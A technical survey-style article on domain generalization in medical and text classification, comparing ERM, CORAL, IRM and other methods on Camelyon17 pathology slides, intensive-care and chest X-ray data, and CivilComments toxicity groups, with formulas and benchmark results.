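The 82.9% figure is still about ten points below the 93.2% at the training hospitals. Some of that gap may arise because the test slides are new, regardless of which hospital they come from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) measured this effect on nine prostate slides from nine patients, all from one institution, using features from seven pretrained pathology models to grade small patches of tissue. Accuracy was between 72% and 80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide,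 and between 47% and 60% when the test slide was left out of training. Grading prostate cancer is harder than finding tumour in a lymph node, so the size of the drop may differ between the two tasks. But comparing patches from slides seen in training with patches from a new hospital mixes the effect of a new slide with the effect of a new hospital.

The one-slide result is encouraging for a hospital about to install such a model, because labelling a single slide takes far less work than building a training set. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, a study of soft tissue tumours, similarly reports that pretrained models performed better on new stains and scanners when the training data included a small number of slides with varied staining.

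### How CORAL and IRM work

Both methods treat each training hospital as a domain and add a penalty to the ERM loss, but they differ in what the penalty encourages to be the same across hospitals.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, tries to make the network's features follow a similar distribution at every hospital. The features are the numbers that the network computes just before its final classification step. One training step works like this:

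1. Draw a batch of patches from two or more hospitals and compute the features of each patch.
2. For each hospital, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features, which measures how they vary together.
3. Add up the squared differences in means and covariances between hospitals.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the classification loss plus a multiple of this sum.

In the form that Koh and colleagues used, the quantity to minimize is

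$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{a} R_a \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{a<b}\left(\frac{1}{p}\lVert \mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2+\frac{1}{p^2}\lVert C_a-C_b\rVert_F^2\right)$$

K is the number of hospitals, R_a is the average loss at hospital a, p is the number of features, μ_a and C_a are the features' means and covariances at hospital a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The subscript F means that the squared differences are summed over all entries of the covariance matrix. If a single feature has mean 2 and variance 1 at one hospital, and mean 5 and variance 4 at another, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 3² + 3² = 18. A feature that measures how pink the patch is might differ this much between hospitals. A feature that measures the shape of the nuclei should differ less, so using it incurs a smaller penalty.

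IRM allows the features to differ, but requires one classifier on top of them to be the best possible classifier at every training hospital. If a feature indicates tumour strongly at one hospital and weakly at another, the best classifiers differ, and the network should drop that feature or change it. Written out in full, this is a nested problem, because checking the requirement means finding the best classifier for each hospital at every step. The practical version of IRM replaces it with a test that needs only a derivative. It multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures whether a small change in w would lower the loss at any hospital:

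$$\sum_{a}\left(R_a \;+\; \lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_a(w\cdot f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where f is the model's output before its conversion to a probability. For a tumour classifier with the usual logarithmic loss, that output is the log-odds s, and the derivative is the average of (p̂ − y)s. Here p̂ is the predicted probability of tumour, and y is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue.

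Suppose a model gives every patch a tumour probability of either 90% or 10%, so that s is 2.2 or −2.2. At hospital A these probabilities are correct, so the derivative and the penalty are both zero. At hospital B, tumour is present in 70% of the patches given 90% and 30% of those given 10%. The derivative is then 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44, and its square, 0.19, is B's contribution to the penalty before multiplying by λ. The model is overconfident at B, and a smaller w would lower the loss there. No single w minimises the loss at both hospitals, so the network can remove the penalty only by changing its features.

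### Why both did worse than ERM

| Method | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital (validation) | Fifth hospital (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |

These averages also come from ten runs each. Given the spread between runs, the standard error of the difference from ERM at the fifth hospital is a little over three points for both methods. CORAL's deficit of 10.8 points is too large to attribute to chance variation between training runs, but IRM's deficit of 6.1 points might be due to chance, since it is just under two standard errors.

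Sun and Saenko designed CORAL for settings where developers already have unlabelled images from the new hospital, so the penalty can pull that hospital's features towards the others. In Camelyon17-WILDS, it can only align the three training hospitals with one another, because it uses no data from the fifth. A network might learn to correct for the colour differences among those three and still respond unpredictably to slides with more distinctive colours.

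IRM is meant for a different kind of shift, in which a feature's link to the label changes between domains, like the film marker in the pneumonia example. Here, every hospital contributes equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so knowing the hospital doesn't help to predict the label. The fifth hospital differs mainly in how the tissue looks, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that Camelyon17 has mostly diversity shift. The IRM penalty also shrinks as the network fits its training data. Once the predictions at all three training hospitals are nearly perfect, p̂ − y is close to zero for almost every patch, and so is the penalty, whichever features the network relies on.

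Koh and colleagues tried three penalty strengths for CORAL and four for IRM, and chose the weakest for each because it gave the highest accuracy at the fourth hospital. The chosen models were slightly more accurate than ERM at that hospital but less accurate at the fifth, so accuracy at the validation hospital was a poor guide to accuracy at another.

These explanations account more easily for a lack of improvement than for CORAL's large drop in performance. Noisy covariance estimates may have contributed to the drop. The network has 1,024 features, so CORAL has to estimate more than half a million covariances for each hospital. Each batch of 32 patches is split between hospitals, which leaves 16 patches or fewer for each estimate. Aligning such poor estimates could distort useful features, though this is a conjecture.

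### Training on varied stains

If colour is the main difference between hospitals, developers can address it directly. Stain augmentation randomly alters the colours of the training patches so that the network can't depend on a particular shade. Stain normalization recolours every patch to a common standard. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which augmentation closed the performance gap on a similar dataset made from the same slides. They put such methods on a separate leaderboard because they wanted the main one to compare general-purpose algorithms that don't rely on knowing what differs between hospitals.

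*Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a compilation of published results on the website Wizwand, lists 95.4% as the best accuracy at the fifth hospital. That result dates from July 2024 and comes from a method based on a self-supervised vision transformer, a network that learned from images without labels. ContriMix is next with 94.6%. The result for ERM with augmentation targeted at the differences between hospitals is more informative. It reaches 92.1%, almost 22 points above plain ERM with the same type of network, although both minimize average loss and differ only in their training images.

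All of these methods were tested on the same ten slides from one hospital, so differences of two or three points among them are weak evidence about which would do best elsewhere. Augmentation also depends on knowing what to vary. It works here because pathologists already knew that staining differs between laboratories, but it would do little for a hospital that sees different types of tumour.

### Foundation models and the hospital's signature

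Most current work in this field starts from a pathology foundation model rather than training a network from scratch. A foundation model is a large network pretrained on unlabelled tissue images from many slides, in some cases more than three million. The model turns each patch into an embedding, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, and developers train a small classifier on the embeddings. Because the pretraining images often come from many laboratories, the embeddings might already ignore differences in staining. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* asks how much of the gap between centres a better representation closes, and how much still requires a method that enforces invariance.

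A better image representation seems to prevent much of the drop in tumour detection performance at unseen hospitals. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* reports that most models it tested scored close to the maximum when classifying whole bowel slides as tumour or normal, even when the classifier was trained without slides from the test source. Scores this high make it hard to tell which models are better.

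However, high accuracy doesn't guarantee sensible probabilities. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of eight models, using patches from one Camelyon17 hospital at a time, and tested them at each of the other four. Adding labelled patches from the training hospital generally improved calibration at the new one, bringing the predicted probabilities closer to the observed rates. In other transfers, where even the definition of a positive case changed, more labels often made calibration worse. Extra labels worsened calibration in 86% to 88% of cases when the AUC on the new data was below about 0.85, compared with 1% to 8% when it was higher. Correcting the probabilities with data from the training hospital was harmful when the classifier transferred badly, so developers can't rely on that correction without some labels from the new site.

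The embeddings still contain information about which medical centre a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced the robustness index to compare how strongly embeddings reflect biology and medical centre. The first version of the index used the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch in the embedding space, and a value above 1 meant that the embeddings reflected cancer type more strongly than medical centre. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2.

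PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026 in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, uses a version that runs from 0 to 1. For each patch, it finds the nearest neighbours and counts two kinds:

- SO neighbours show the same type of tissue but come from another centre.
- OS neighbours show another type of tissue but come from the same centre.

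It ignores neighbours that match the patch on both counts or on neither, because they don't show which kind of similarity is stronger. After adding up the counts over all patches, the index is

$$\text{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

With 300 SO neighbours and 100 OS neighbours, the index is 0.75. A value below 0.5 means that patches from the same centre tend to lie together even when one shows tumour and the other doesn't.

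PathoROB covers 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several PathoROB authors work, a classifier could identify which centre a patch came from with 88% to 98% accuracy, using the embeddings of current models. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 models tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the index. Models with more pretraining data tended to score higher. Combining stain normalization with a correction to the embeddings reduced the errors linked to medical centres but did not eliminate them. Developers now use the benchmark to promote their models. *Atlas 2* (2026) presents its models as the most robust available, but Aignostics, the company behind them, also helped to create PathoROB.

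### What the index leaves out

The index compares models on different sets of patches, and this weakness is most serious on the Camelyon slides. The calculation leaves out patches that have no SO or OS neighbours, and which patches these are depends on the model. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that between 54% and 90% of patches had no such neighbours among the 11 nearest used for this dataset. Nearly all the neighbours of these patches were of the same tissue type and from the same centre.

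Grisi and colleagues propose a margin, CRoMa, that scores each patch by comparing its average distance to its five nearest SO neighbours with its average distance to its five nearest OS neighbours. The margin ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the SO neighbours are closer on average. They computed it for 20 pathology models on 20,400 Camelyon patches. To see what the embeddings contain, they also predicted each patch's tissue type and centre by a vote among its nearest neighbours. The table shows six of the models.

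| Model | Accuracy for tumour | Accuracy for centre | Robustness index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| H-optimus-0 | 98.2% | 96.5% | 0.659 | 0.05 | 31.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
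| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |

These models detect tumour with similar accuracy because most patches can be classified correctly from their neighbours at the same centre. A patch from a new hospital has no such neighbours. Hibou-L reaches 97.1% accuracy, yet it places almost every patch closer to the wrong type of tissue from the same centre than to the right type from another centre. Even Virchow2 has a margin of zero or less for about one patch in eight.

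The new margin and the index rank the models similarly, and ranking them by how well the centre can be predicted from their embeddings gives almost the same order. The margin's main advantage is that it shows which patches are at risk. Grisi and colleagues also found that models with higher median margins lost less accuracy when a classifier was trained on data that made the centre a useful shortcut.

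A model whose embeddings carry a stronger signature of their source can still be more accurate on new slides. In the prostate test by Ebbert and Della Corte, HistoEncoder's embeddings revealed the slide of origin 90.3% of the time, more than any other model's, but HistoEncoder was also the most accurate on new slides, at 59.7%. For Virchow2, the figures were 81.0% and 47.2%. HistoEncoder was pretrained only on prostate tissue, which may have given it better features for grading. The test's nine slides are too few to settle the matter, but they show that a model's ability to ignore a slide's source is separate from its ability to recognize disease.

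### Fine-tuning for robustness

Developers can train the foundation model a little further instead of correcting its embeddings afterwards. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues did this for ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) and raised the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. On the Camelyon part of the benchmark, the index rose from 0.544 to 0.901 for UNI2-h and from 0.019 to 0.702 for Phikon-v2. The older Phikon improved only from 0.011 to 0.244.

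Phikon-v2's embeddings suggest that the signature comes from the scanner. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings clustered by centre, with no relation to tumour. Patches from three of the five Camelyon centres, which used the same scanner model, formed one cluster, while the other two centres, each with a different scanner, formed their own. After fine-tuning, the embeddings clustered by tumour and had almost no relation to centre. None of these centres had supplied data for the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to new sources.

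Filiot and colleagues did not disclose how their method works, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out. That paper offers an open alternative, SPECTRA, which learns from a set of tissue samples prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven scanners. The images are aligned, so a given spot of tissue appears in all 91 combinations. In each step, SPECTRA takes 900 spots under two combinations and trains the model to match each spot with its counterpart. Leaving aside some weights for similar tissue, the loss for spot i is

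$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{900}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where s_ij is the similarity between the embedding of spot i under one combination and that of spot j under the other, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The loss is small when a spot is much more similar to its own counterpart than to the other 899 spots. Because all the candidates share one stain and one scanner, the model can't find the match by colour.

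SPECTRA is an invariance method like CORAL, but it has much better information to work with. Between two hospitals, CORAL can't tell a difference in staining from a difference in patients, since both change the distribution of features. Between two scans of one slice, any difference is technical. (Different stains require neighbouring slices, which are nearly but not exactly the same tissue.)

All seven models that SPECTRA fine-tuned improved on the PathoROB robustness index, by between 0.048 and 0.366. These gains somewhat overstate the improvement, because the developers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. A cleaner test used scanners and stains absent from training, though the spots of tissue were the same. Across scanners, the models found the right counterpart among 256 candidates at least 99% of the time, compared with 75% to 98% before fine-tuning. Across stains, they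 found it 88% to 93% of the time, compared with 56% to 83% before.

Accuracy changed far less than the index. Averaged over PathoROB's three datasets, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier changed by half a point or less for every model. This is unsurprising, because accuracy was already high and the classifier could use neighbours from a patch's own centre. A large rise in the index therefore does not measure how many more tumours a model would find at a new hospital.

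### From patches to whole slides

Pathologists diagnose patients from whole slides, so a bias in single patches might average out over the thousands of patches in a slide. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested this with six foundation models and four datasets, each with slides from two centres. They trained classifiers that combine the embeddings of all the patches in a slide into one prediction. Across training sets, they varied the link between centre and diagnosis from none to complete, where every slide from one centre is positive and every slide from the other is negative. In the test slides, centre and diagnosis were not linked.

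When hospital and diagnosis are correlated in training, the problem is a subpopulation shift with four groups, one for each combination of hospital and diagnosis. If the correlation is perfect, two of the groups are missing from training and it is no longer a subpopulation shift. Camelyon17-WILDS tests a different problem, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Its classes are balanced at every hospital, so knowing the hospital doesn't help a model predict the label during training. Models fail because patches from the new hospital look different from those they were trained on.

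The bias did affect slide-level predictions. Accuracy fell for all the models and datasets as the link grew stronger, though by very different amounts. On lymph node slides from Camelyon16, an earlier dataset, the best model, CONCH, averaged about 79% accuracy across the five strengths of the link with the simpler of two ways of combining patches. Virchow2 averaged 65% and H-optimus-1 56%, while guessing would give 50%.

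Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard correction that removes each centre's typical shift and scale from every feature. It lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and classifier. On Camelyon16 it helped in nine of 12 cases, but on a set of breast cancer slides it hurt in 11 of 12. A likely reason is that when most slides from one centre are positive, the disease contributes to that centre's typical shift and scale, so ComBat removes some of the disease signal too.

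## Intensive-care and chest X-ray models moved to new sites

In Camelyon17-WILDS, every hospital supplies the same proportion of tumour patches and follows the same labelling rule. With patient records and chest X-rays, hospitals also differ in how common a disease is, which patients they test and how staff record the results. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared eight training methods on both kinds of data. None reliably beat ERM at a site absent from training. Specialized methods clearly improved on ERM only when the researchers added a strong spurious correlation to the data, and even then they recovered little of the lost accuracy. Later studies mostly found the same for general-purpose methods, though some methods built for hospital records have done better.

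### The data and the reference models

The intensive-care data come from eICU, a database covering more than 200 US hospitals. A recurrent network uses the first 48 hours of a patient's vital signs and other measurements, along with age, sex, weight and admission diagnosis, to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Of the 30,680 patients, 11.5% died there. The X-ray network is a DenseNet-121 that predicts either eight findings at once or pneumonia alone.

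| Use | Intensive care | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Midwest, West and Northeast (18,007 patients) | Boston and Stanford (441,224 images) |
| Validation | Hospitals with no recorded region (1,846) | Bethesda (112,120) |
| Test | South (10,827) | Alicante, Spain (99,934) |

Zhang and colleagues tested on the South because its patients looked the most distinctive, as 20.8% are African American, compared with at most 8.3% in any training region. They chose the Spanish hospital because it is the only one outside the United States and because earlier work found that models transferred worst to it.

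The eight methods include ERM, CORAL and IRM. Group DRO gives the most weight to the training site with the highest loss. VREx penalizes the variance of the loss across sites, and RVP penalizes its standard deviation. IGA is designed to learn features whose relationship to the label is the same at every site. MLDG simulates the move to a new site by repeatedly holding out some of the training sites.

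Two reference ERM models are trained on data from the test site, one on that site alone and the other on all sites together. Koh and colleagues lacked the data to make a comparison with the first.

### Results on the unaltered data

The scores below are AUCs at the test site, averaged over five repeats of the whole procedure. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | ERM | Best other method | Trained on test site only | Trained on all sites |
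|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.879 | 0.876 (MLDG) | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Eight X-ray findings | 0.862 | 0.857 (IRM) | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| Pneumonia | 0.718 | 0.756 (CORAL) | 0.841 | 0.812 |

Adding the South's own patients to the training data did not improve predictions of deaths in intensive care there. Training on them alone gave a lower score, probably because there were fewer of them. Predicting for the South without training on its patients is still domain generalization under the definition based on mixture weights. But an unseen region may be similar to the training regions, so a good score here is weak evidence that a method can handle change. The South also pools 52 hospitals, so the model could do badly at a few of them and still score well overall.

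The X-ray models did lose accuracy, especially for pneumonia, where ERM scored 0.123 lower than the model trained in Spain. CORAL scored 0.038 higher than ERM, but ERM's score had a standard deviation of 0.053 across repeats, so the gain is only about 1.6 standard errors. CORAL was slightly worse than ERM on the eight findings together. IGA and MLDG did much worse than ERM on both X-ray tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the strength of the invariance penalties on the intensive-care data. The best setting was close to zero, which is effectively ERM. When the new site is not really different from the training sites, forcing the features to be the same across sites can only discard useful information.

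### Five versions of the data

To find out when the specialized methods do help, Zhang and colleagues made four altered versions of the data to go with the original:

- Corrupted label: the model receives an extra yes-or-no feature, which is a copy of the true outcome with some entries flipped. The flip rate depends on the region.
- Correlated noise: the patient's weight gets random noise that tends to be higher for patients who die in the training regions, and lower for them in the South.
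- Biased sampling, sex hidden: the researchers drop patients until death is much more common in one sex, and remove sex from the inputs.
- Biased sampling, sex visible: the same, but the model also sees the patient's sex.

They applied the first two only to the intensive-care data, and biased sampling to both.

In the most extreme corrupted-label version, the flip rates are 0%, 10% and 20% in the three training regions, 50% in the validation set and 90% in the South. If 100 of 1,000 patients die in the region with a 10% flip rate, the feature is "yes" for 90 of those who die and for 90 of the 900 survivors. A patient with a "yes" then has a 50% risk of death, and a patient with a "no" has a risk of 10 in 820, or 1.2%. In the South, with the same death rate, the two risks are reversed. A model that used only this feature would have an AUC of one minus the flip rate, which is between 0.8 and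 1 in the training regions but 0.1 in the South.

| Flip rates in training | ERM | Best other method | ERM, separate validation set | Best other method, separate validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) | 0.678 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) | 0.697 | 0.757 (IGA) |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) | 0.865 | 0.868 (IRM) |

The first two columns of scores come from models selected on held-out patients from the training regions. With the strongest false clue, IGA beat ERM by almost 0.1, but its score was worse than guessing and far below the 0.879 that ERM reached without the extra feature. When the clue was uninformative on average, the advantage disappeared. The table also favours the specialized methods, because the best of the seven was picked after seeing the test scores and may have done well partly by chance.

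The methods did not always bring a gain when the false clue was strong, either. In the harshest correlated-noise versions, no method scored above 0.281 when models were selected on the training regions. Most methods, including ERM, did better when the training regions differed more. In one comparison, ERM rose from 0.388 to 0.556 and RVP from 0.418 to 0.655. This agrees with the theoretical result that a few diverse domains can help more than many similar ones.

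Like the film marker in the pneumonia example, the corrupted label produces something close to a subpopulation shift if patients are sorted into four groups by outcome and feature value. But the training methods were given only each patient's region, and in the extreme version the feature was misleading in the same direction in all three regions. Group DRO might have done much better with the four groups than with the three regions.

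### Biased sampling and fairness between the sexes

For the biased samples, Zhang and colleagues set the Midwest death rate to 80% for men and 5% for women, with somewhat smaller differences in the West and Northeast. They reversed the pattern in the South, to 10% for men and 50% for women. Raising a death rate means discarding survivors. For example, if 100 of 1,000 men die, keeping all 100 who died and only 25 of the 900 survivors gives a rate of 80%.

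They then compared true positive rates, the share of deaths that the model had predicted. With sex hidden from the model, ERM's rate in the South was 25 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap grew to 53 points when sex was visible, and the AUC fell from 0.766 to 0.652. Hiding sex only partly protected the women, presumably because other measurements, such as height and weight, reveal it.

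The specialized methods did not reliably help. On the X-rays with sex hidden, MLDG reduced the gap from ERM's 31 points to 16, but its AUC was 0.590, compared with 0.640 for ERM. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method improved both fairness and accuracy, though the averages contain a few small exceptions. For example, with sex visible and a separate validation set, VREx reduced the gap in the intensive-care data from 53 to 40 points and raised the AUC from 0.689 to 0.718. Both differences are under two standard errors, so they are weak evidence against the conclusion.

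### Choosing a model without the target site

Using the target site to choose a method's settings would defeat the purpose of the test. Zhang and colleagues found that the specialized methods beat ERM on Colored MNIST, the digits with misleading colours, only when the researchers chose settings using the test domain.

They compared two realistic options: pooling held-out patients from all the training sites, or reserving a whole site for validation. Pooling requires nothing extra but favors models that use any clue the training sites share. In the extreme corrupted-label version, reserving a site raised ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678, a far larger gain than any change of training method produced. But the researchers had given the validation set a flip rate of 50%, between those of the training regions and the South, so it was bound to expose models that relied on the false clue. On the unaltered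 data, using a separate site lowered ERM's scores on all three tasks by 0.008 to 0.021. A validation site is useful to the extent that it resembles the target in the ways that matter, and on Camelyon17, performance at the fourth hospital was a poor predictor of performance at the fifth.

The same difficulty appears with many more patients. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, combined nine intensive-care databases from three continents, with 400,000 patients in total. Their method adds a penalty when a model's predictions are too high or too low on average in any one database:

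$$\sum_{e}\Big[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar{r}_e^{\,2}\Big]$$

Here e is a database with n_e observations, ŷ_i is the prediction for observation i, and r̄_e is the average error in that database. Setting γ to 1 gives ERM. In the theory for linear models, larger values protect against shifts larger than those among the training databases. Londschien and colleagues chose γ by holding out each training database in turn and taking the value with the best average result. This usually gave a γ between 1 and 4, which suits another general adult unit. It is too small for the most unusual targets, such as a Chinese children's hospital, because cross-validation can only prepare a model for differences as large as those among the training databases.

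### Average, worst case and a mislabelled experiment

Zhang and colleagues define the goal of domain generalization as a low error in the worst of all possible environments:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^{e}(f)$$

Koh and colleagues instead score domain generalization by average error over the test distribution, and use the maximum only for subpopulation shift. Here the average and the maximum are the same, because Zhang and colleagues report results from one unseen site. Which setting a study belongs to depends on whether its test domains also supplied training data, not on whether it reports an average or a worst case.

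Bellot and van der Schaar had earlier tested a domain generalization method on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. Zhang and colleagues point out that the training and test domains overlapped considerably, and judge that the experiment fits subpopulation shift better. A good score in it is therefore no evidence of how well the method would work at a third hospital.

### Newer methods for hospital records

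The 2021 result for general-purpose methods held up in a recent test on eICU. In *Domain Generalization under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) held out each of the four regions in turn and used the first 24 hours of data to predict death. ERM had an average AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.803 for the best of 12 existing alternatives and 0.792 for IRM.

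Their own method, PRISM (unrelated to Koyun's paper of that name), reached an AUC of 0.825 and was the best in every region. It deals with differences between hospitals in which measurements staff take, and when. Doctors order more tests for patients who are getting worse, so this pattern of testing helps to predict death. PRISM first trains one network to fill in hidden measurements and another to reproduce the pattern of testing, without using the outcomes. It then makes four copies of each patient's record with different measurements removed, and learns from the copy with the highest loss. The first stage alone raised the AUC to 0.819, almost four fifths of the total gain. That stage may improve the model for any hospital, including those in the training data, so the gain does not necessarily show greater robustness.

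Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, instead try to remove the effects of each hospital's practices from the model's features. They train a second network to predict the hospital from those features, and train the main model to make that prediction fail. They also add a penalty similar to IRM's. Trained on three hospital systems and tested on a fourth, the model had an AUC of 0.842, compared with 0.819 for ordinary training, and its probabilities were better calibrated. The two methods performed almost equally at the training hospitals, so this is a clearer gain in robustness than PRISM's. But the result comes from a single held-out system, and Zhang and Li give no error bars. They also assume that a hospital's practices affect the record but not the outcome, which is doubtful when the outcome is death or readmission and the practices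 include treatment.

There is also evidence that accounting for testing habits can help models transfer. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models on patients admitted to one Boston hospital on weekdays and tested them on weekend admissions. A model that also learned to predict which tests would come next, and when, transferred better than models that left this information out. However, a change of day is a much milder shift than a change of hospital.

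Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that whether to keep or discard such information depends on why it predicts the outcome. One of their examples is donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. At a clinic that prescribes it only in advanced cases, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near. A model trained there would overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug early. In another example, two hospitals use different monitors, so the same patient produces different readings. Calibrating the measurements would fix that, but reweighting the training patients would not. Butler and colleagues therefore recommend mapping the causes of a shift before choosing a method. They report no test scores from new hospitals, but their framework gives a reason to doubt that any single penalty will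 work everywhere.

The largest reported gains come from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*. Their method, UdonCare, doesn't use hospitals as training domains. It groups patients by branches of the standard hierarchy of diagnosis codes, estimates a vector r that describes a patient's group, and subtracts the part of the patient's features p that points in the same direction:

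$$h = p-\frac{p\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

When trained on eICU data from outside the Midwest and tested on the Midwest, UdonCare predicted readmission with an AUC of 0.621. IRM scored 0.583, ordinary training 0.513, and a model trained on the Midwest itself 0.693. UdonCare closed 60% of the gap between ordinary training and the Midwest-trained model, and IRM closed 39%. The ordinary model was barely better than guessing, which left unusual room for improvement, so these gains don't necessarily contradict the 2021 result. The main experiments in the UdonCare paper move models from publicly to privately insured patients, or from earlier to later years, rather than to new hospitals.

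These studies narrow the 2021 conclusion but do not overturn it. General-purpose penalties still improve little on a sound ERM baseline, while methods that address a known feature of hospital records can raise the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03.

### When local patients are worth more

Zhang and colleagues found that training a model on a hospital's own data beat domain generalization in almost all their experiments. Londschien and colleagues measured how many patients this takes. For predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, a day ahead, their penalty lowered the squared error by about 1% on several unseen databases and about 3% at the Chinese children's hospital, if γ was well chosen. But a model trained on fewer than 100 patients from that hospital did as well as the one trained on the large external databases.

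They distinguish three situations by how many local patients a hospital has data on. With very few, the hospital should use the external model unchanged. With more, it should adjust the external model to the local data, for example by keeping the questions in its decision trees but updating the values at the ends. With enough local data, the external patients' data no longer helps, and the hospital should train its own model from scratch. The amount of local data at which one approach overtakes another depends on the task and on how unusual the hospital is.

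## Classifying toxic comments across demographic groups

CivilComments-WILDS is the clearest example of subpopulation shift in WILDS. A model must detect toxic comments on online articles, and the same eight demographic identities appear in the training and test comments. The score is the model's accuracy on its worst group. In 2021, a model trained with standard empirical risk minimization (ERM) classified 92.2% of all comments correctly but only 56.0% in its worst group. Group DRO, which gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss, raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments raised it nearly as much, and in a later comparison without group labels, Group DRO did no better than ERM.

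### The comments and the sixteen groups

The dataset contains 448,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and a majority vote decided whether it was labeled toxic. Crowdworkers also marked which identities each comment mentions, regardless of its author's identity. The identities are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

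Koh and colleagues randomly divided the articles into three sets, with 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. None of the test articles appear in training, but because the division was random, comments that mention Muslims, for example, follow the same distribution in both sets, and the overall mix of groups hardly changes. The shift comes from the scoring, which measures performance on each group separately, as if that group were the whole test set.

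Each identity has two groups, toxic and non-toxic comments, for a total of sixteen. The split by label matters because 12,101 of the 13,361 test comments that mention Christians are non-toxic. A model that never flagged anything would classify 90.6% of these comments correctly but miss every toxic one.

A comment can mention several identities, so the groups overlap, and at least 46% of the test comments mention none. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the sixteen groups, but not for comments outside them or for narrower sets, such as comments that mention both Black and LGBTQ people. Many such combinations are too rare for a reliable accuracy estimate.

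### Two kinds of error

The 2021 baseline is DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, trained further on the comments with ERM. It mostly failed by missing toxic comments. For example, it caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions. Most comments are harmless, so a model trained with ERM can keep its average loss low by flagging few comments.

A second kind of error becomes visible when training gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal importance. The table shows the accuracy of models trained this way and the share of test comments that are toxic. The shares in the training data are similar.

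| Identity mentioned | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

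The more often comments about an identity are toxic, the more often the models wrongly flag the harmless ones. They flag 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people but only 7% of those that mention Christians.

Different rates of toxicity across groups have the same effect as different baseline risks at two hospitals. Suppose a rude phrase is three times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, whichever identity they mention. Among comments about Christians, the odds of toxicity are 1,260 to 12,101, or about 0.10. The phrase triples them to 0.31, a probability of 24%. Among comments about Black people, the phrase raises the odds from 0.46 to 1.38, a probability of 58%. A model that flags comments with a probability of toxicity above 50% will flag the phrase in comments about Black people but not in comments about Christians.

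This link between identity and toxicity also holds in the test data, so a model that uses it has higher average accuracy. But people who write harmless comments about Black, White or LGBTQ people are more likely to have them wrongly marked as toxic, which is visible only when the model is scored separately on each group.

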